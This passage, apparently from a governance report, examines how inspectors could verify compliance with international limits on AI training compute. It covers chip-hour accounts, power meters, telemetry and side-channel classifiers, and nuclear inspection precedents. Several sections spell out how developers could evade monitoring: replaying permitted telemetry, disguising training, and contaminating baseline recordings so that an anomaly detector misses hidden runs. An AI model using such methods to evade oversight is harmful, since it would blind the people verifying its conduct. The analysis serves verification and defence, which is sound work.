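If all four claims are true, every large use of AI chips must be compliant. Replay and attestation test the first, and an AI verifier tests the second by reading the files. The last two are about completeness. A secret cluster in a locked room of a known building falls under the fourth.

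A developer trying to avoid detection will break whichever rule is easiest to break unnoticed. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared work on known machines 80% of the time and a hidden site 20% of the time. The developer would build the hidden site, so the whole system would catch it only about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could also combine small violations, doing half the forbidden work on known machines and half elsewhere. They suggest setting each threshold at half the level that would cause concern. They define large-scale work as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and most of their methods would miss much smaller jobs.

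Inspecting the supplied files cannot establish the fourth claim, because a developer with a hidden second cluster could hand over exactly the same files as a developer without one. A careless developer might reveal the cluster, for instance by leaving the name of an undeclared model in a log. Otherwise, the inspecting party needs evidence from outside the files, such as chip purchases or the cluster's load on the power grid.

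Cankaya's working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves unknown data centres out of its scope. When a reader objected that governments could help companies build them, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and said the solutions were more political than technical.

### An account of every chip-hour

Missing work is easier to detect on known machines, because the inspecting party can work out how much computing they could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour.

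1. Inspectors list every accelerator on the site and count them during a visit. Cameras then show whether any leave.
2. They multiply the number of chips by the time available. For the invented run, 10,000 chips over 2,400 hours make 24 million chip-hours.
3. They subtract the declared work, which they test by replay.
4. They subtract idle time and failures, as far as the evidence supports them.
5. They examine what is left and assume the worst about it.

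The account for the invented run might look like this.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | 24,000,000 | Chip count and cameras |
| Declared training | 22,800,000 | Replay of randomly chosen intervals |
| Failures and restarts | 720,000 | Fault logs, replaced parts and drops in power use |
| Idle time | 360,000 | Power use close to the idle level |
| Unexplained | 120,000 | None |

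If the chips had worked at full speed for all the unexplained time, they could have done about 4.3×10²³ operations, a little over 1% of the declared run. That could be acceptable under an agreement that limited only very large training runs.

The other entries are also uncertain. If 300 of the 1,000 intervals pass replay, the inspecting party can be about 95% confident that no more than eight are false, but eight intervals take up about 180,000 chip-hours, which is more than the unexplained remainder. The inspected party could also report a secret job as a failure, since a machine stops contributing to the declared work in either case. At nearly five failures a day, the 720,000 chip-hours attributed to failures come to about 1,500 per failure, equivalent to the whole cluster stopping for nine minutes. An inspector can compare that with how long such clusters normally take to recover, and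 can check that power use fell each time.

A larger gap can exist inside the hours that the account treats as explained. The developer reports 40% utilisation, but suppose the machines really achieved 44%. The difference is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.04 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5×10²⁴ operations,

which is eight times the most that the unexplained hours could hold. At 44%, the cluster would finish each 2.4-hour interval of declared work about 13 minutes early and could spend those minutes on something else. Over the whole run, this adds up to nine days' use of all 10,000 accelerators. Every interval would pass replay, and the account would show no missing time.

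To find this gap, the inspecting party has to know how fast the declared code should run. It can time the replay on a smaller cluster, but a smaller cluster spends less time moving data between machines, so its speed doesn't carry over exactly. The developer could also submit code that is slower than it needs to be. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster is an open research problem. An error of four percentage points in that estimate would hide all 3.5×10²⁴ operations. Network taps and memory challenges could help by showing what the machines sent and held.

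The inspecting party can also limit how leftover chip time can be used. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the links between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to exchange the gradients for a large training run, so spare hours from many groups would be hard to combine.

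### What a power meter can rule out

If each accelerator in the invented run uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts and uses about 34 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 100 days. An inspecting party could measure this with its own meter on the power feed, without relying on the developer's software.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden computing is possible for a given power reading. This is difficult because the energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage, and the developer controls all four.

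In measurements on an Nvidia A100 accelerator multiplying large tables of numbers, one operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all number formats. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values being multiplied. Multiplying zeros uses little energy because few of the chip's transistors have to switch.

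A cheat can exploit this range by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy saved on hidden work. The reading looks honest as long as it is no higher than an expensive version of the declared work would produce. This gives a limit:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range in cost + slack in overhead) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation.

The overhead is the power that a chip draws without doing declared work, which varied by about 41 watts.

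Suppose the invented accelerators used the same energy per operation as the A100. The range in that figure would leave about 10.5 GWh for hidden operations, and the overhead would leave about 1 GWh more. At 0.76 picojoules per hidden operation, the lowest figure Kimpson and colleagues assumed for the 16-bit format, that is enough for 5.4×10²⁵ operations. But the chips had time for only another 5.2×10²⁵, because they were already 40% busy. The meter reading would therefore not lower the limit already set by the chip count.

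Kimpson and colleagues express their results as a percentage of the most computing the machine could do in the declared format. In the worst case, a meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in an 8-bit format runs twice as fast. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value in its range that most helps the cheat. They also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%, which for the invented site would be as much computing as the whole declared run. With the strictest extra conditions they considered, including replay of the declared work at the same operating point, the limit fell to 5.9%. The missing 3.5×10²⁴ operations are 4% of the site's capacity, so the meter could miss them even under those conditions.

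These measurements come from single accelerators, and Kimpson and colleagues leave larger systems and external meters to later work.

A meter is more useful for catching a developer that overstates its work. At 1.10 picojoules each, the declared operations would need at least 10.6 GWh. If the site used only 5 GWh, the run can't have taken place there as described. A meter can also show that a machine logged as idle or broken was busy. But total energy use doesn't show what kind of work the site did, because training a model, answering users and simulating the weather could each use 34 GWh.

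### Recognising training from its power pattern

Power use from moment to moment contains more information than the total. Training involves calculating gradients and updating the weights, which answering users does not. Much of the time in a weight update goes to moving data to and from memory, so power use dips briefly.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for such patterns in telemetry, a chip's readings of its own power, temperature and activity. They trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records from nine types of accelerator. Of their 93 training jobs, 59 were disguised. The classifier averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, each left out of its training data for the test. On the hardest kind, it detected only 43% of the training.

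The main weakness, ahead of accuracy, is that the developer's own software reads the telemetry. A developer could record the readings from a permitted job and play them back while a forbidden one runs. An AI verifier that classified the work from those readings would again classify them correctly but miss the forbidden job.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 accelerator, so their measurements didn't rely on the developer's software. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

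They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, with one exception. When fine-tuning changed only a small add-on, in short bursts between ordinary inference, detection fell to 48–88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. At the upper end, hidden training takes more than three times as many chip-hours, and the developer has to account for those hours.

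A classifier can miss a disguise that its designers never thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that instead records the permitted work and raises an alarm at anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, typically within three seconds. Some of these episodes lasted only about five seconds, compared with 13 minutes per interval in the invented run. Nobody has yet tested the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it.

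The permitted recordings must also be authentic and complete. Kimpson found that when the recordings contained no idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. Training that ran during the recording was far more dangerous. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training without raising any extra false alarms. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and know independently what the machine was doing.

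False alarms are another problem at scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 27,000 a day across 10,000 accelerators. An inspecting party could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large hidden training run would need many chips. Ignoring isolated alarms would make small jobs easier to hide.

### Finding machines nobody has declared

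All these measurements need an inspector or a sensor at the site. For unknown sites, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Chips can be tracked because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Secret data centres can be hard to find by searching because developers can spread a training run over several modest buildings, none of which looks unusual. Shavit likewise based his proposal on the large physical and logistical footprint that training leaves because it needs specialised chips.

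The national account works like the one for a single site. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that it delivered 12,000 accelerators to companies in one country. Inspectors count 10,000 in data centres, 300 in repair and 200 scrapped, so 1,500 are missing. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, those could do about 5×10²⁴ operations. The method is much less precise for a large country. If the country had a million accelerators, a 1% error in the records would be 10,000 accelerators, as many as in the whole invented cluster.

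Chips that entered the country before tracking began are the hardest to count. For new chips, inspectors could monitor what leaves the factory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a Cold War precedent. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

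Other outside evidence varies in what it can detect and in who controls it.

| Evidence | What it can detect | Main source of error | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chips delivered but missing from the declared sites | Smuggling, resale and older stock | Manufacturers and sellers, possibly under the inspected state's authority |
| Power and cooling data | A large load with no declared purpose | Other industries use power too; private generators bypass the grid | Utilities, usually in the inspected state |
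| Satellite images | New buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Can't show what the chips compute; misses small or underground sites | The inspecting party or a commercial operator |
| National intelligence | Plans, purchases and communications | Gaps, deception and sources that a state won't reveal | The state that collects it |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts, or with the records | Rehearsed answers and fear | Inspectors ask, but the inspected state can put pressure on staff |
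| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation that staff know about | Silence, mistakes and malice | Individual members of staff |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements because they are less robust than the main methods. The research group Epoch AI compiles a public database of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates a site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. This works well for huge projects that companies announce. A hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators would be harder to find, because it would draw only 14 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres, and could sit inside an existing factory. Dividing it among ten buildings would reduce each load to 1.4 megawatts.

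An image is most useful when it contradicts a specific claim. If a developer says a building is a warehouse, an image showing a new substation and rows of large cooling fans is a good reason to visit. An AI verifier could make such comparisons for thousands of sites, as long as the images come from a source the developer doesn't control.

States have often agreed not to obstruct each other's satellites. In a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbade interference with such surveillance and seven that forbade concealment, all in treaties between two states. They warn that states rarely demand a special inspection when the suspected state has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual readings, for example from power grids or chip exports, should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

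### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret cluster needs people to buy the chips, install them, keep them running and use the results. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification, and each can address all four of their claims. These methods need little new technology, so states could introduce them sooner than secure chips or network taps.

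Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. People's decisions aren't independent, though, because a credible threat against their families could silence all of them at once. Violations may also need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues consider these methods unlikely to be reliable against small operations because only a few people have to keep the secret.

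Interviews are more informative when inspectors already have records to compare with the answers. An inspector could separately ask two engineers on the invented run what happened on a day when the log shows a six-hour failure. If one remembers a cooling fault and the other an urgent job for another team, the inspector has a reason to examine that day more closely. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help in future but warn that governments could abuse it.

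Intelligence services can look for a hidden site without the other state's permission. But sharing the evidence may reveal how the service obtained it, and a third party can't easily verify it. A state with a motive to accuse its rival could also exaggerate the evidence. Intelligence may therefore be most useful for deciding where inspectors should look.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states could already enforce a slowdown by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry. Like embedded evaluators, they could notice undeclared projects. However, foreign inspectors would see many of the secrets that an AI verifier is supposed to protect. They would also find it harder to uncover a project that a government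 ran outside the company with separate staff.

### North Korea and South Africa

Nuclear inspectors have long had to test whether a declared inventory is complete. To do this, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

North Korea submitted its first inventory to the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, waste and equipment, and the results contradicted this account.

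The inspectors could date the material because plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241, half of it in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes almost all the americium from the plutonium, and it then builds up again. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has changed after one year and 9% after two, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several separations in different years, and the plutonium didn't match the waste that should have come from the same operation.

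The IAEA concluded that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared, but couldn't determine how much. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, and showed its board American satellite images of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its inventory later that year. Its enrichment plant had produced weapons-grade uranium for more than a decade without international inspection, so the IAEA had to check whether the declared stock was everything the plant had made. Inspectors used the plant's old operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared the estimate with the declared stock. The two didn't match at first, so the inspectors investigated the differences with South African staff.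 In 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Then, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The uranium from the weapons was already part of the declared stock, so the inventory had passed inspection while the uranium's purpose stayed secret. After the announcement, inspectors traced the uranium transferred to and from the weapons programme and concluded that all of it had been returned.

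An account of chip-hours has the same limitation, because it can balance without showing what the chips were used for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. It also mattered that South Africa gave inspectors wide access to sites, records and staff. The country had already given up its weapons, so it had good reason to want the inspectors to succeed.

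The comparison with nuclear material fails most seriously on physical traces. Plutonium carries evidence of its age that nobody can remove by editing a file. A chip that has spent 100 days training a forbidden model keeps no lasting record of the numbers it multiplied, and its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Uranium that enters an enrichment plant must also either leave it or stay inside, so missing material leaves a gap in the plant's balance. A developer can copy a finished model onto a small drive without leaving such a gap.

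Inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct more than ten years of production because the uranium was still there to measure against the records. For AI, someone has to measure the computation while the chips are running. If the inspecting party installed its meters on day 60 of the hypothetical run, it would have its own evidence for the last 40 days, but only electricity bills and whatever records the developer had kept for the first 60.

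## Handle mismatches and word the verdict

Some checks will fail even when the developer is honest, because disks break, software has bugs and staff forget to record things. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspecting party treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for widening disclosure and investigation until they can tell whether a mismatch came from error or malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open.

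### Five kinds of mismatch

The best next test depends on which check failed.

| Mismatch | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A failed disk; deletion under an agreed storage limit | The developer destroyed the file | Regenerate the file by replay and hash it |
| Wrong hash | A flipped bit; an export that changed the formatting | The developer edited or swapped the file | Hash a backup copy; search for a single flipped bit |
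| Failed replay | An unrecorded software version or batch size; a faulty accelerator | The log names the wrong data, code or weights | Replay on other hardware; find the first step that differs |
| Disagreement between checking computers | A bug; different rounding; a borderline judgement | One side sabotaged its computer to leak information or block a verdict | Give every computer a case with a known answer |
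| Unexplained chip-hours | Slow restarts; idle time that nobody logged | Undeclared work | Compare those hours with power readings and tap records |

A developer could delete a challenged file and claim the disk failed. This excuse is less useful if the developer has to report every loss as soon as it happens, because a loss reported before the challenges are drawn can't be a reaction to them.

A wrong hash doesn't show how much of a file changed. If the developer hashed the file in blocks, the checking program can find the block that no longer matches. In a one-megabyte block, it can flip each of the eight million bits in turn and check whether any flip restores the committed hash. At a hashing speed of one gigabyte per second, this takes just over two hours. A match recovers the original block and explains the mismatch. If no flip works, the damage was more extensive or somebody edited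 the file.

After a failed replay, the verifier can use the records for each step to find where the two histories diverge. If only one accelerator's share of that step is wrong, and the same accelerator makes mistakes on test calculations, the cause is probably a hardware fault. If the tap's hashes show that the machines read a different batch from the one in the log, the log is false.

A known test case can expose a faulty checking computer, but someone who sabotaged the computer could program it to pass obvious tests. The test case should therefore look like an ordinary challenge.

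The pattern of unexplained chip-hours matters as much as the total. The invented run's account left 120,000 chip-hours unexplained. Thousands of short gaps after recorded failures would suggest slow restarts. A single 12-hour gap across all 10,000 accelerators would have the same total but look much more like an undeclared job.

Nuclear inspectors use separate words for an inconsistency and for a serious warning sign. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, and it may have an innocent explanation. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diverting nuclear material, or a problem that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion. Examples include tampering with the agency's equipment, denial of access and a question that follow-up work has not resolved. An AI agreement could record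 each failed check as a discrepancy and define when it becomes an anomaly.

### False alarms add up

Suppose 0.1% of checks on honest records fail. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent checks fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With the 300 challenges used for the invented run, it is 26%. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every million would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

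A single failure is therefore weak evidence. If 1% of a developer's records were false and the checks caught every false record they sampled, 1,000 checks would almost certainly produce a failure. But an honest developer would also have a failure 63% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of cheating by only 1/0.63, or about 1.6.

Weak tests suffer most from this problem. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a test detects only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines. Auditing about 3,000 requests would catch the provider 95% of the time. The example assumes no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest provider would also fail at least one of those 3,000 checks 95% of the time.

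The number of failures is more informative. In 1,000 checks, an honest developer would average one failure, and a developer with 1% false records would average 11. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a software bug can make hundreds of checks fail together. The two sides would have to group failures that share a cause before counting them. They would also have to measure the false-alarm rate on honest work before the agreement starts.

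### Repeat tests, fault allowances and wider disclosure

Repeating a failed check filters out most random faults. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident, the chance that any of 1,000 honest checks fails twice is about 0.1%. But a damaged file or a missing setting will make the check fail every time.

Either side could abuse repeat runs of the AI verifier. Suppose the verifier misses a particular violation 10% of the time. A developer that could demand up to five attempts and keep the best result would get a pass 41% of the time. The inspecting party could ask for repeats with slightly different questions and learn a little more secret information from each answer. The procedure should therefore fix the number of repeats, keep the files and the question the same, and count every result.

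A fault allowance is the number of failures the two sides tolerate before anyone makes an accusation. Suppose they tolerate four in 1,000 checks. An honest developer would exceed this about 0.4% of the time, and a developer with 1% false records would exceed it 98% of the time. But a developer that kept its false records to 0.2% would exceed it only 18% of the time. With no allowance, that developer would have at least one failure 95% of the time. Inspectors should still investigate every failure within the allowance, to stop a developer from using it for deliberate violations.

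The inspecting party could exploit the allowance to extract secrets by deliberately causing faults in its own checking computer. Cankaya counts one leaked bit per fault, but the leak could be larger if the inspecting party sees which checks failed, because the choice of which four checks fail out of 1,000 can encode about 35 bits. Releasing only the number of failed checks, from zero to four, would limit the leak to just over two bits.

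Wider disclosure can settle some mismatches that remain after the check is repeated. In Cankaya's draft, a successful check releases little more than the challenged hashes, and a failed one could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The developer might next load neighbouring files into the sealed environment, then let experts from a third country examine them, and finally admit inspectors. A guilty developer could use these stages to gain time or overwhelm the experts with irrelevant files, and the inspecting party could fake a disagreement to get access to trade secrets. Deadlines and a fixed list of files for each stage would limit these tactics. Repeating the check first and widening disclosure last takes the least effort.

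### Appeals in the auditor-in-a-box

The auditor-in-a-box prototype has an appeals process for when its model wrongly flags something. Its designers reason that if a flag is wrong, some context must exist that would show this. The flagged party gets a limited time to provide that context in one of two ways.

- It can make a minimal correction to the data and run the check again. For example, it might fix a typing error that triggered the flag.
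- It can propose a second question whose answer explains the first. If the model flagged the name of a public figure, the second question might establish that the name belongs to an internal product.

The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal using prompts that both parties have signed, so neither party can use the appeal to extract data or widen the inquiry. A dishonest party could still keep submitting small changes until one got through. To discourage this, the design makes the prototype's append-only ledger public. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The ledger also records rejected questions and every appeal filed or rejected. Repeated attempts to find a loophole would leave a long list of rejections, unlike the occasional correction expected in an honest party's record.

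This process would be less reliable between rival states than its designers think. They think it can resolve nearly any dispute, and that it lets them make the model more sensitive because the flagged party can clear false alarms. But a developer could practise on its own copy of the model and submit only the appeal that works, so the ledger would show nothing suspicious. An honest developer may also have lost the evidence that would clear it. The process also doesn't correct wrong approvals, because nobody appeals them.

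Correcting the data also conflicts with early commitment, because a corrected file no longer matches the committed hash. In an AI agreement, the developer would have to keep the original and submit the correction as a separate, dated record.

### Clarification and challenge inspection in arms control

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation. The other state has ten days to reply and say how its explanation resolves the doubt. If the answer is inadequate, the treaty organisation's Executive Council can seek more information and have experts write a factual report. The doubting state can then ask the council for a special session.

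A state can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory without completing those steps first. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, the council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Neither state involved can vote. The council can also consider charging an abusive requester for some of the cost.

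Twelve hours would be enough to stop a forbidden training job and clear the machines' memory, but not to remove 10,000 accelerators unnoticed. Challenge inspections for AI would therefore work best for finding undeclared machines.

States are reluctant to use this power. Governments have accused others of breaking the convention but have not requested a challenge inspection. A neutral body might make requests easier, but agreements between two states seldom create one. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms-control agreements. In 95% of the arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. International bodies ran only 21% of all arrangements but handled nine of the 13 challenge verifications. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would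 need to create a neutral body deliberately.

Iran's nuclear programme shows what can happen when clarification fails. For years the IAEA asked Iran to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material at three locations, but did not receive technically credible answers. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligation to cooperate. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material. The board did not find that diversion had taken place, only that the evidence to rule it out was missing.

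Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran signed an agreement on resuming inspections in September 2025 and declared it terminated in November. In February 2026 the agency asked for access to tunnels at Isfahan after satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. By June 2026 the agency had regained access only to the Bushehr power station. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, but couldn't say how much remained or where it was.

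An account can be incomplete through no fault of the state under inspection. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* says the IAEA couldn't verify some of Ukraine's declared material in 2025 because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, but found no sign of a proliferation concern. A verdict of "unable to judge" therefore needs to include the reason.

### What a yes or no leaves out

An AI verifier that can answer only yes or no gives the same "yes" whether the evidence is weak or strong. Suppose honest developers pass a check 95% of the time. If the check relies only on the developer's own files, cheating developers might pass 90% of the time, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.06. If it relies on independent records and cheating developers pass only 5% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 19. A "no" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a proven violation, a lost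 file or an inconclusive assessment. Rowstron's system at least separates "false" from "unsure" and "error".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes a related mistake in which an audit is right about the model it examined but misleads people about the company, for instance because the company uses a riskier model elsewhere. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, each with an example conclusion and a list of what the audit could miss. At the lowest level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. The highest level is meant to withstand deception by a well-resourced company or state, and might be ready in late 2027 if substantial investment begins soon.

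The IAEA already varies its wording with the evidence. The IAEA reached these conclusions for 2024.

| Conclusion | States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | Wider access to information and sites, with the evaluation complete |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 | Evaluation of undeclared material unfinished, or no right to the wider access |
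| Specified items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | Agreements that cover only those items |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left inspection as agreed | 5 | Voluntary agreements with nuclear-weapon states |
| No conclusion | 15 | An outdated form of agreement |

The difference between "all" and "declared" is completeness. The IAEA explains that the outdated agreements suspend both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to check it, so the final row isn't an accusation either.

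### Three verdicts for the invented run

Suppose the agreement allows up to 5×10²⁵ operations in a training run, and the developer declares the example run of 3.5×10²⁵. The declaration could lead to any of three verdicts, depending on the evidence.

If the AI verifier has only the developer's files, the verdict might be:

> Based on files supplied by the developer, the verdict is compliant. The files describe a run within the limit, but no independent record confirms that they are authentic or complete.

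This wording discloses almost nothing more about the run than a plain "yes" would. But it reveals that the inspecting party has no independent evidence, which might embarrass both governments.

If taps and meters covered the site throughout, the verdict could go further:

> Site 1 was compliant on days 1 to 100, based on independently captured records. The verifier challenged 300 of the 1,000 intervals, and all 300 passed. The amount of unexplained computing was too small to change the result. This verdict does not cover other sites.

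The unexplained hours are too few to matter. Even if the developer understated utilisation by four percentage points, and the machines trained at full speed during every idle, failed or unexplained hour, the total would be about 4.2×10²⁵ operations. The verdict gives the site, the dates and the size of the sample. It leaves out the 120,000 unexplained chip-hours because a rival could use the exact figure to infer how reliably the cluster runs.

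Now suppose that delivery records list 16,000 accelerators for the site, but inspectors can find only 10,000:

> The verifier is unable to judge whether the run stayed within the limit because the account is incomplete. The records examined show no violation, but accelerators missing from the account could have taken the run over it. The reason for the gap is not yet known.

At the same utilisation, the other 6,000 chips would bring the total to more than 5.5×10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. This wording discloses the most, because the developer learns what the inspecting party knows about chip deliveries, and other readers learn that the site may hold more chips than anyone has counted. Leaving out the number of missing chips limits what those other readers learn.

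The agreement would also need a wording for a proven violation. The parties should settle all the wordings before the first inspection, when neither knows which one it will receive. Otherwise, a government facing an awkward result would argue over the wording. A fixed list also protects secrets. A simple program that chooses one of eight approved wordings releases at most three bits, whereas a model writing its own explanation could reveal much more.

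The parties also have to agree on what follows from each verdict. If "unable to judge" had no consequences, a developer that expected to fail would benefit from losing its records. If it carried the same penalty as a violation, the inspecting party could punish an honest developer by disabling its own meters. One workable rule would give the parties a deadline to fill the gap in the evidence, restrict new training runs at the site until they do, and lift the restriction if the inspecting party's equipment caused the gap.
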